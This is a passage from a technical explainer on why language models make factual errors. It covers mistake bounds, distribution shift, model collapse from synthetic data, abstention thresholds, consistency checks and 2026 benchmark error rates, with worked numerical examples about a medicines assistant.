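A generator succeeds in the game if it eventually stops making errors, whether it has made a million of them or only one, at step one million. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold therefore count the errors. With clean data and a finite list of N candidates, their generator makes at most log₂ N errors, rounded down, however long the game lasts. The limit is 5 errors for 50 candidates and 19 for a million.

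The method gives each candidate a starting weight of 1. The generator always outputs an unseen string that maximizes the total weight of the candidates containing it. After each new example, the method drops the candidates that don't contain the example, then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that doesn't contain the generator's last output.

The doubling never raises the total weight, because the generator's output had at least as much weight behind it as the adversary's example. The weight of the true language doubles with every error, so after m errors it is 2^m. It can't exceed the total, which started at N, so m is at most log₂ N. The generator needs no feedback for this, because it only computes which of its outputs would have been errors if a given candidate were true.

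For an infinite list, a method can keep the number of errors to one that grows with the logarithm of the true language's position on the list, but the last error may then come later. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any method that matches earlier guarantees on the time of the last error must sometimes make a number of errors proportional to the true language's position. They also extend their bounds to data with false examples, where the bounds allow more errors as the noise increases. In the factory, no fixed limit on the number of errors would hold, since at least 2% of the outputs are errors in one of the cases.

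Panigrahi and colleagues allow errors to continue forever but limit their rate, meaning the long-run share of steps at which the generator errs. A rate of zero still allows infinitely many errors, for example at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They prove that for every rate above zero, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest any generator can achieve. For some collections, the adversary can prevent a generator from ever producing a valid string. All of these collections are uncountable, and the examples contain no false strings. With clean data and a countable collection, a generator can eventually stop making errors.

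A low error rate can be misleading if the generator repeats itself. A generator that outputs the same valid string 99 times for each new false one has an error rate of 1%, but nearly all of its distinct outputs are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study generators that are not allowed to repeat a string, and they find the same kind of hierarchy.

### The claim that every computer program must hallucinate

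A separate argument for inevitable errors doesn't depend on training data. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu and colleagues count any difference between a model's answer and the correct one as a hallucination. They use *diagonalization*, a classic method for constructing something that differs from every item on a list:

1. Number all the models, and number all the questions.
2. Define the correct answer to question n as one that none of the first n models gives.
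3. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and on every later question, and the same holds for every other model from its own number onwards.

If every model on the list always finishes its answer, a computer can in principle find the correct answers by running the models, but no model on the list can answer every question correctly. More training doesn't help, because the list can include the further-trained models.

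The correct answers in the proof are chosen based on the models, whereas the highest safe dose of ibuprofen doesn't depend on what any model answers. Some real problems can't be solved by any program, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but people who ask about medicines don't need the answers to those problems.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but dispute its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that together make up a tiny share of what people ask. They prove that the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes with enough training data of high enough quality.

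A lookup table shows how both results can be true. If the frequency of questions follows a power law with exponent 2, a table with the correct answers to the 608 most common questions covers 99.9% of requests. The table lacks answers to infinitely many other questions, but its error rate is at most 0.1%. With an exponent of 1.1, the same error rate would require about 6 × 10²⁹ answers. Errors that are negligible in theory can therefore remain common no matter how much data a developer could collect.

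### Testing a real assistant

A real assistant handles only finitely many questions and answers. A large enough table could hold a correct answer to every question it can receive, so the computability argument sets no lower bound on its error rate. Theorems about what happens eventually don't set one either, whether they show that errors will stop or that breadth is impossible. But the factory argument and the limit of log₂ N errors apply to finite systems, because both hold at every stage of the game.

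The developer can look for persistent errors without buying more data. An auditor groups the questions by how many records answer them and measures the assistant's error rate in each group against a trusted reference. If the error rate is 10% for questions with two records, 2% for those with ten and close to zero for those with 100, more records should help. If the rate stays at 2% from ten records to 1,000, new records from the same sources will probably repeat the same mistakes.

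The auditor should run this test at a temperature near zero, because at temperature 1 random slips can look permanent. Common questions may also be easier than rare ones, or attract more myths, so a difference in error rates between them may not come from the amount of data. If the developer can afford to train a second assistant on a random tenth of the records, the auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the two assistants on the same questions.

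## Correct for a different use and for data made by other models

The bounds so far assume that the assistant's users ask the same mix of questions as its training data contains. Real users may ask more often about rare medicines, or live in a country with different approved doses. This difference between the training data and actual use is called a *distribution shift*, and a developer has to correct a bound for it before applying it to real users. The training data can also shift when developers train new versions of the assistant on text that older versions wrote.

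### When only the mix of questions changes

Suppose the assistant is wrong on 0.1% of questions about common medicines and on 40% of questions about rare ones. If 95% of the questions concern common medicines, its error rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.1%

In a specialist clinic, where 30% of the questions concern rare medicines, the same assistant has an error rate of

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 40% ≈ 12.1%

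The total variation distance between the two mixes is 25 percentage points. If the error rate on each kind of question stays fixed, the overall error rate can change by at most this much. It would change by the full 25 points only if the assistant were always right about common medicines and always wrong about rare ones. The two error rates are 39.9 points apart, so the overall rate changes by 39.9% of 25 points, or about 10 points.

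The limit holds in both directions, so it also converts lower bounds:

error rate in use ≥ lower bound for the training mix − total variation distance between the mixes

This conversion is crude. In the earlier case, the assistant's singleton rate of 20% combines 5% for common medicines with 60% for rare ones, so common medicines make up about 73% of the records. If users ask about both kinds equally often, the two mixes differ by 23 points. Subtracting this from the bound of 16.5% leaves no positive lower bound. Applying Theorem 3 to each kind separately is much better. It gives about 1.3% for common medicines and 55.3% for rare ones, before subtracting the calibration gap for each kind. The average for users who ask about both equally is 28.3%, so the shift raises the bound. This calculation assumes that, within each kind, the questions users ask have the same relative frequencies as in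 the training data.

Kalai and colleagues expect a mismatch to raise error rates. That is likely if users ask unfamiliar questions, but a shift can also lower the error rate. If only 1% of the questions concern rare medicines, the assistant's error rate falls to 0.5%.

### When the correct answers change too

A regulator may lower the maximum dose of a medicine after the developer has collected the data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that allows for this. They study rules that answer yes or no, such as whether a dose is safe, and prove that

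error rate in use ≤ training error rate + d₁ + share of changed answers

The training error rate is the rule's error rate on the training distribution. The term d₁ is twice the total variation distance between the two mixes of questions. The last term is the probability that a question's correct answer differs between the two settings, calculated under whichever mix gives the smaller value.

Suppose the clinic's mix applies and 1% of the answers have changed. The bound is then 2.1% + 50% + 1% = 53.1%, although the actual error rate can't exceed 13.1%. The 50% term is twice as large as it needs to be, because an error rate is a probability and can't change by more than the total variation distance, which is half that term. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) states the result with that distance, which gives 28.1% here.

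The same reasoning works for generators and for lower bounds. The error rate in use is at least the error rate on the training mix minus the total variation distance between the training and in-use question mixes minus the share of questions whose valid answers have changed. For example, if an assistant errs 10% of the time on its training mix, the distance between the mixes is 0.03, and 1% of the questions have changed answers, the assistant errs at least 6% of the time in use.

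Ben-David and colleagues see two problems with d₁. Nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample without knowing more about the distributions, and it counts differences that have no effect on the rule's errors. Their main theorem therefore uses a narrower measure. It concerns a developer who picks a rule from a family H, and its upper bound on the error rate in use is the sum of four terms:

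- **The training error rate.** The developer can measure this.
- **Half of the HΔH-divergence.** Any two rules in the family disagree on some share of the training questions and some share of the users' questions. This term is the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of rules.
- **A sampling term**, 4 × √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/c))/m). It allows for estimating the divergence from m questions of each kind, where d is the VC dimension of the family and the bound holds with probability 1 − c.
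- **λ.** This is the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule in the family achieves.

The developer can estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell training questions from users' questions. For the two mixes above, the best classifier assigns every question about a rare medicine to the clinic and all others to the training data. It is wrong on 5% of the training questions and 70% of the clinic's. The term is 100% minus the sum of these error rates, or 25 points. In general, the term can be smaller than the total variation distance, because the classifier can only use distinctions that correspond to a disagreement between two rules.

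The sampling term is small only for simple rules. With a million questions of each kind and 95% confidence, it is 2.3 points for a VC dimension of 1 and 68 points for a VC dimension of 1,000. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula guarantees nothing for them.

λ is the term that requires correct answers from users' questions. Suppose two countries have different approved answers to 10% of the questions, and the rule doesn't take the country into account. Whatever it answers to those questions is wrong in one country or the other, so λ is at least 10% if people in both ask the same mix. The theorem also holds with the two settings exchanged. The error rate in use is therefore at least the training error rate minus the other three terms.

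A developer who has a few checked answers to users' questions can give them extra weight in training. Ben-David and colleagues show that giving weight w to the error on users' questions, and 1 − w to the error on the training data, multiplies the gap due to shift by 1 − w. With w = 0.8, a gap of 30 points becomes 6. But a few checked answers give only a noisy estimate of the error on users' questions, so the best weight depends on how many there are. In their sentiment classification tests, intermediate weights did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

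### What a log of users' questions can't settle

Unanswered questions are easy to collect, and many methods try to use them to adapt a model. These methods usually assume *covariate shift*, which means that only the mix of questions changes and each question keeps its correct answer. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this assumption doesn't guarantee success, even when combined with either a small divergence or a small λ. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is a case in which the method has at least a 50% chance of producing a rule that is wrong at least half the time in use. The learner needs both a small divergence and a small λ, or some other assumption.

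The proof again uses two worlds. Suppose the records cover only odd-numbered products, all lactose-free, while users ask only about even-numbered ones. The family contains rules of the form "products up to some number contain lactose, and later ones don't".

1. Odd and even numbers alternate, so the divergence is close to zero for this family.
2. No product appears both in the records and in users' questions, so no correct answer has changed.
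3. In world 1, all even-numbered products are lactose-free. In world 2, they all contain lactose.
4. The records and the users' questions are identical in both worlds. Any answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%.

λ is zero in world 1 and nearly 100% in world 2, but the learner has no way to find out which it is.

Reweighting, a popular remedy, gives more weight to training records that resemble users' questions. A catalogue of 100 products, adapted from two examples in the same paper, shows how it can succeed or fail. According to the records, products 1 to 70 and 91 to 100 contain lactose, and 71 to 90 don't. The best rule of the form above draws the line after product 70 and is wrong about the last ten products. Users ask only about these ten, so every answer they get is wrong. Reweighting moves the line to product 100, which corrects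 all of those answers.

If the manufacturer has removed the lactose from products 91 to 100 since the developer collected the records, the original rule is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The developer sees the same records and questions in both cases, but a few checked answers would be enough to tell the cases apart.

These results describe the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings in which unlabelled examples provably help. Most of the sample can then be unlabelled, and the learner needs only as many labelled examples as the VC dimension would normally require. But they also found that, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample must grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

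A generator guessing among 100 possible answers does even worse than a yes-or-no rule, but unlike the rules in these theorems, it can abstain.

### Shift in language models

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) examines how wrong a corrected error rate can be when the model cannot observe part of the shift, for example when carers ask about children without mentioning age. Its method covers text generation as well as classification.

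An evaluator who has only training questions can estimate the clinic's error rate by counting each question about a rare medicine 0.30/0.05 = 6 times and each of the others 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 times. This gives the 12.1% from above. Lin and colleagues limit the error that omitted variables can cause in such an estimate:

|true error rate − estimate| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The evaluator can calculate σ, which measures how much individual errors scatter around their predicted rate, and ν, which grows as the weights become more unequal. In the example their product is about 0.17. C_Y measures how much including the omitted variables would improve the prediction of errors, C_D measures how much it would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely these two effects are related. If the omitted variables explain 10% of the remaining scatter and raise the average squared weight by 10%, C_Y × C_D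 is 0.1. With ρ at its maximum of 1, the true error rate lies between 10.3% and 13.8%.

Nobody can calculate ρ, C_Y and C_D from the data, so Lin and colleagues suggest comparing them with the influence of variables the evaluator can observe. The method also requires that every question users ask had some chance of appearing in the training data, so it can't estimate errors on questions about a medicine approved after the data was collected.

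The error rate on each kind of question can also change, even if only the wording is different. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a language model that answers only when its score passes a threshold. The experimenters set the threshold on a standard prompt format, so that at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong. When the prompt asked for explicit reasoning steps, 20.3% of the answers given at the same threshold were wrong. Correcting for the mix of questions would not have accounted for this increase. With formal academic phrasing, 7.8% were wrong, only slightly more than with the standard format.

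Generators can also cause a shift themselves, because a language model bases each new token partly on the text it has already written, including any mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how these mistakes add up within a single output. If the output must match a target exactly, one wrong token makes it incorrect. With an error probability of 0.1% per token, 39% of 500-token answers would contain an error. In ordinary language, most wrong tokens are harmless, and an error counts only once the text has taken on a meaning from which the model can't get back to a correct answer.

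### Errors inherited from earlier models

Suppose a share s of each new model's training data comes from its predecessor, and each round of training adds errors to a share a of the outputs. If a model passes on all the errors it inherits, then

new error rate = a + s × previous error rate

The error rate settles at a/(1 − s), where the new and previous values are equal. The table shows how it changes when a is 2% and the first model has no predecessor.

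| Rounds after the first model | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 9.4% | 12% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 13.7% | 22% |
| Limit | 4% | 20% | 100% |

The result depends on where the errors come from. If 2% of human records are false and training adds no errors, a is (1 − s) × 2%, because human records make up only a share 1 − s of the data. a then falls as s rises, and the error rate stays at 2% for every s. Only errors that arise in training accumulate. If training adds half a point per round to the 2% of false human records, the error rate settles at 3% for s = 0.5 and at 7% for s = 0.9.

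This is a toy calculation, not a theorem about real models. It assumes that errors never cancel and that nobody corrects them, for example by filtering the generated records with a checker.

### Losing rare facts

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, models lose the rare parts of the original distribution. Later, their output bears little resemblance to it and often varies much less.

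Rare facts can disappear even if every model matches the frequencies in its data perfectly. Suppose a model trained on the assistant's 100 million records generates 100 million new ones, and the next model trains only on those. A fact with a single record has a probability of one in 100 million, so there is a 37% chance that no new record contains it. If none does, later models cannot recover it. After ten rounds, about 84% of these facts are gone.

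Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a process must end with a model that produces only one output, though this could take on the order of 100 million rounds for 100 million records. They also prove that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve shrinks the variance to zero.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then had each model generate the training text for the next. Performance on the original text declined noticeably when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept a random 10%. They generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably removed rare text faster than ordinary sampling would have.

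### Replacing the original data or adding to it

Developers don't usually throw away old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared both practices. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new data set of the same size. When this replaced the previous data, the loss on held-out stories rose from round to round. When they added it to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

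Models that generate molecular structures also remained stable when the data accumulated. For image models trained on photographs of faces, the loss still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and the models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove, for linear models, that the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow if the data accumulate. Each round adds the same amount of squared error when new data replace the old, but with accumulation round i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², because only 1/i of the data carries that round's random noise and the error is squared. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

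This argument relies on random errors that partly cancel, which false facts may not do. In the toy calculation, suppose each model trains on error-free human records plus an equally large set of outputs from each earlier model. The error rate of the nth model is a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This rate grows very slowly, but it has no limit below 100%. With a = 2%, the tenth model errs 5.9% of the time and the hundredth 10.4%. If each model's outputs replace the earlier data instead, the tenth model errs 20% of the time. Keeping the original data is clearly worthwhile, but the proof for linear models doesn't show that the share of false facts stops growing.

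### A small share that never goes away

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether more data still help when a fixed share of them is synthetic. For linear regression with many more examples than input variables, they find that

squared error ≈ σ²d/n + s²c²

Here d is the number of input variables, n the number of examples, σ² the random noise in the answers, s the synthetic share, and c² the average squared gap between the answers the synthetic and real sources would give. More examples shrink the first term but not the second, so the error levels off unless s approaches zero.

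Dohmatob and colleagues say a synthetic share of 1% can cause this, and *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, puts the figure at 0.1%. The formula contains no threshold, so any fixed share produces a floor, but a small share produces a very low one. If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 input variables, a synthetic share of 1% sets the floor at 0.0001, and the developer needs a million examples before the first term is that small. A share of 10% raises the floor to 0.01, and the first term shrinks to that size with 10,000 examples.

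Dohmatob and colleagues call any data "synthetic" if it comes from a different source than the test data, so human records from another country would count too. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor on the error. In their analysis, the best weight for these examples approaches zero as the amount of data grows. That amounts to discarding them, which a developer can do only by knowing which examples are synthetic.

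The evidence for language models is weaker than the theory. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 on mixtures of original and generated stories, moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from more data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but didn't train long enough to see that.

These findings are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use "collapse" for an error that keeps growing from round to round. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for an error that stops falling as data are added. An assistant whose error rate settles at 4% has collapsed only by the second definition.

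### A lower bound for diffusion models

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, prove upper and lower bounds on how far such models drift from the true distribution. They believe theirs is the first lower bound of this kind for any diffusion model, with or without recursive training. In each round, a model trains on the mixture

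qᵢ = (1 − s) × true distribution + s × output distribution of model i

Nothing in the data marks which examples are synthetic.

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's neural network estimates the *score*, the direction in which the probability of the data increases most steeply. Let ε² be the squared error of this estimate, added up along the path from noise to output and averaged over all paths. Khelifa and colleagues measure drift with the *χ²-divergence*, the average squared relative difference between two distributions. If a model makes half of all outputs 10% more likely than they should be and the other half 10% less likely, its χ²-divergence from the true distribution is 0.01.

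Their main inequality limits the divergence that one round of training adds:

¼ × v × ε² − C × ε⁴ ≤ χ²(model i+1, qᵢ) ≤ 4 × ε² + c × ε⁴

The numbers C and c don't depend on ε. The *observability* v, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score error that remains visible in the finished output. Some errors along the path cancel before the end. If all of them did, v would be zero and the lower bound would disappear.

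The result rests on these assumptions:

- The score error is small. ε² must be at most 1, and also at most v/(8C).
- The error is finite along the paths the model takes, and a standard formula for comparing random processes, Girsanov's theorem, applies to them.
- No rare paths dominate, either because the model makes them vastly more likely than they should be or because they carry most of the score error.
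- The process starts from the right noise and runs in infinitely small steps, so neither adds any error.

Khelifa and colleagues cite a formula in which the number of examples needed for a small score error can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They expect images to need fewer examples than the formula implies because images have a simpler underlying structure.

For v = 0.5 and ε² = 0.04, ignoring the ε⁴ terms, the added divergence is between 0.005 and 0.16. The lower end is above zero, so a diffusion model with visible score errors can't reproduce its training distribution exactly.

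Over many rounds, fresh data dilute the old errors. Mixing multiplies the model's differences from the truth by s, and χ² squares those differences, so the divergence is multiplied by s². The accumulated divergence then behaves like a sum in which an error from m rounds ago has weight s^(2m). At s = 0.9, an error from ten rounds ago keeps 12% of its original weight, and at s = 0.5 it keeps about a millionth. This result assumes that the score errors have a finite sum over all rounds, and that the training mixture doesn't put too much weight on outputs whose probability the model gets badly wrong.

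If the score error never falls below some fixed value of ε², the divergence from the truth can't settle at zero. It keeps returning to at least roughly

(1 − s)/(16 × (1 + s²)) × v × ε²

The factor in front is 0.025 for s = 0.5 and 0.0035 for s = 0.9, so the guaranteed drift is smaller when there is more synthetic data. The experiments show the opposite, so although the formula shows that the drift persists, it is a poor guide to the drift's size. When a model was trained on a simple ten-dimensional distribution for 20 rounds, its output spread out more and more with 10% fresh data but remained stable with 90%.

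The χ²-divergence, like the total variation distance, includes differences in the proportions of valid outputs, so none of these figures is an error rate. A bound on errors would require showing that the drift moves probability to invalid outputs.

Khelifa and colleagues left open whether such a chain of models approaches a final distribution. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that it does in an ideal case with perfect scores and exact sampling, but that the final distribution still differs from the true one. The difference comes from truncation, which means that developers stop removing noise slightly before the end because the score is hard to estimate there. The small blur that remains builds up over the rounds and degrades fine detail more than coarse structure. Stopping closer and closer to the end in later rounds prevents the build-up, at least when there are no other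 errors. The bounds from Khelifa and colleagues don't include this effect because they set up their model so that truncation adds no error.

### What to measure

A developer needs three measurements to correct a bound or a test result. The first is the share of each kind of question in actual use, which the developer can estimate by sorting a recent log. The kinds should be defined so that the assistant's error rate differs between them, for example by grouping questions by how many training records answer them. In the clinic, misjudging the share of questions about rare medicines by one percentage point changes the estimated error rate by 0.4 percentage points.

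The developer next measures the error rate for each kind of question, using questions as users worded them and checking the model's answers against current references. This also catches cases where the correct answer has changed since training. A random sample of all questions is inefficient because 1,000 questions in the 95/5 mix would include only about 50 on rare medicines, giving a margin of error of about 14 points for that kind. About 370 questions on rare medicines would reduce the margin to 5 points. The developer can then calculate the overall error rate for any new mix without further testing, as long as the error rates for each kind stay the same.

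The synthetic share is the hardest to measure. Detectors of machine-written text make mistakes, and *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) shows for one such detector that the guarantees on both false alarms and misses weaken when the texts differ from those used to calibrate it. Suppose a detector flags 20% of the assistant's new records. If it flags 5% of human-written texts and 80% of machine-written ones, the synthetic share is (20 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 20%. But if it flags 15% of human-written texts about medicines and 70% of machine-written ones, the share is (20 − 15)/(70 − 15) ≈ 9%. The developer should therefore calibrate the detector on medical texts of known origin or, better, record the source of every text when collecting it.

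The larger the synthetic share, the more precisely it must be estimated. In the toy calculation with a = 2%, the error rate settles at 2.2% for a synthetic share of 9% and at 2.5% for 20%, so the detector's uncertainty hardly matters. But if the share is estimated at 90% and is actually 95%, the error rate settles at 40% instead of 20%.

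## Reduce errors by removing an assumption of the bound

A lower bound holds only when its assumptions do, so removing any one of them may allow fewer errors. A developer can remove three of the assumptions, but each removal has a drawback.

| Assumption | How to remove it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The generator must answer every question | Let it abstain | Some questions go unanswered |
| It knows only its training records | Check its drafts, or let it look things up | Checking takes effort and blocks some correct answers |
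| Its outputs follow the distribution of its data | Sample only the most probable answers | Outputs vary less, and shared mistakes become more common |

### When to say "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer is worth one point, an abstention is worth nothing, and an error costs L points. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected value is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if

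p > L/(1 + L)

The assistant should therefore answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when the penalty L is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9.

The medicines assistant has no record for about 20% of users' questions. A blind guess among 100 answers is right 1% of the time, so the assistant should abstain on all of these questions if L is above 1/99. Abstaining removes errors on 19.8% of all questions and gives up correct answers on only 0.2%. It also makes the calibration gap δ large, so Theorem 3 no longer guarantees any errors.

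Abstention is less useful against false records. The rule depends on the probability that an answer is true, but the assistant learns from training how often its records give that answer. On the contested questions from the two-worlds example, the records are split evenly, so an assistant with a penalty above 1 abstains and avoids those errors. If all the records on a question repeat the same mistake, the assistant assigns the wrong answer a high probability and gives it at almost any penalty.

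With a penalty of zero, the threshold is also zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most benchmarks score models this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even its grading instructions may rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

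They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% incorrectly because it abstained on 63.2%. When they instructed both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything, which raised its accuracy to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so abstaining was better for any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer.

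### Two drafts and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for a simple remedy. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy has three steps:

1. The model writes two independent drafts.
2. The same model sees the question and both drafts and judges whether the drafts are consistent.
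3. If they are, the first draft becomes the answer. If not, the answer is "I don't know".

In the first part of the experiment, the questions included no scoring rule. The error rates below are the differences between the published scores for penalties of 0 and 1, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
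|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 percentage points of errors and 10 of correct answers, so it improves the score if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer. The break-even penalty is even lower for the other three models.

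In the second part, each question came with its scoring rule, which specified how confident the model should be before answering. The next table gives the average score per question, with one point deducted for each error.

| Model | Rule not stated, no check | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated, no check | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
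| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and combining it with the check gave the best scores. The remedy also raised accuracy by one or two points when the rule set no penalty for errors, but Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure in that case: the model picked the better of its two drafts and never abstained. The finding that the remedy helps at every stated penalty therefore depends partly on this switch. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can't adapt its procedure to the penalty when the question doesn't state it.

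With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although it was instructed to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. Stating the penalty therefore isn't enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right. People also rarely say how sure they want the model to be in ordinary use.

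The consistency check needs no outside information, because it relies on guesses varying from draft to draft. If the medicines assistant guesses evenly among 100 answers, two drafts agree only 1% of the time, and errors on the missing questions fall from 19.8% of all questions to about 0.2%. If it always repeats the same guess for a given question, the drafts always agree and the check removes no errors.

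### Error rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. A score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one. A model's error rate is therefore its accuracy minus its index.

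The calculation agrees with another figure from the same benchmark for GPT-5.5. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, which implies an error rate of 37%. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*, its hallucination rate was 86%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Those questions were 43% of the total, and 86% of 43% is also 37%.

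For some of the newer models, only the index and an upper limit on accuracy are available. Their accuracy is at most the third-highest score, because they are not among the top three.

| Model | Time of ranking | Index | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | April | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% |
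| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Autumn | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Autumn | 54 | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% |

The best index rose from 33 to 54 between April and autumn. Claude Fable 5.1 is wrong about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was in April, but it answers more questions and gets more of them right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher index despite lower accuracy because it makes fewer errors.

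About 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers are correct. That is just enough for a positive score at a penalty of 3, but at a penalty of 9 the model would score higher by always abstaining. The 76% applies only to the benchmark's questions, and users who ask easier ones will see fewer errors.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful. In early September, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a rate this low by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it can answer very few correctly.

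### Filtering the drafts

A checker can also use information that the generator lacks, such as the approved product information for each medicine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that the checker catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers:

- wrong drafts released: 100 × 0.10 = 10
- correct drafts released: 900 × 0.95 = 855
- drafts withheld: 90 + 45 = 135, or 13.5%

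The filter reduces the share of released answers that are wrong from 10% to 1.2% (10 of 865). If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the generator and catches only half of the errors, 5.5% of released answers are wrong (50 of 905).

On missing questions, a checker trained on the same records as the generator accepts correct and wrong guesses at the same rate on average, because the argument about drawing the answers after training applies to any judge. If 99% of the guesses are wrong before filtering, about 99% of those released are wrong too. The checker can reduce errors on these questions only by rejecting more guesses of both kinds.

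Instead of withholding 13.5% of the drafts, the assistant could try again until the checker accepts one. This is safe if errors are equally likely on every question, but not if they are concentrated on some questions. Suppose the assistant guesses evenly among 100 answers on about 10% of the questions and answers the rest correctly. Even with the good checker, about 91% of the guesses that eventually pass are wrong, because the assistant usually makes many wrong guesses before a correct one, and the checker may accept any of them. Overall, 9.2% of the released answers are wrong, compared with 1.2% if the assistant abstains after the first rejection.

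### Learning from a judge of validity

A developer can also use a checker during training. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* studies learners with access to an *invalidity oracle*, which tells them whether any output they submit is invalid. The oracle can be the compiler for mathematical formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or it might be a pharmacist for medicines.

A learner could avoid errors by repeating its training examples, so the paper also requires it to cover new valid outputs nearly as well as the best error-free model in a given family. The number of queries needed depends on whether the learner must choose a model from that family.

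Suppose every model in a family gives the correct dose half of the time and otherwise some other output, a different one for each model. Only one of these other outputs is valid. If there are a million models, a learner that must choose one may have to query hundreds of thousands of outputs to find it. A learner that can build its own model doesn't need to search, because it can always give the correct dose. The paper proves that the first kind of learner sometimes needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the data. The second kind can always manage with far fewer, using this method:

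1. Choose the model that fits the training data best among those that can't produce any output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw outputs from it and submit each one to the oracle. If none is invalid, use this model.
3. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and return to step 1.
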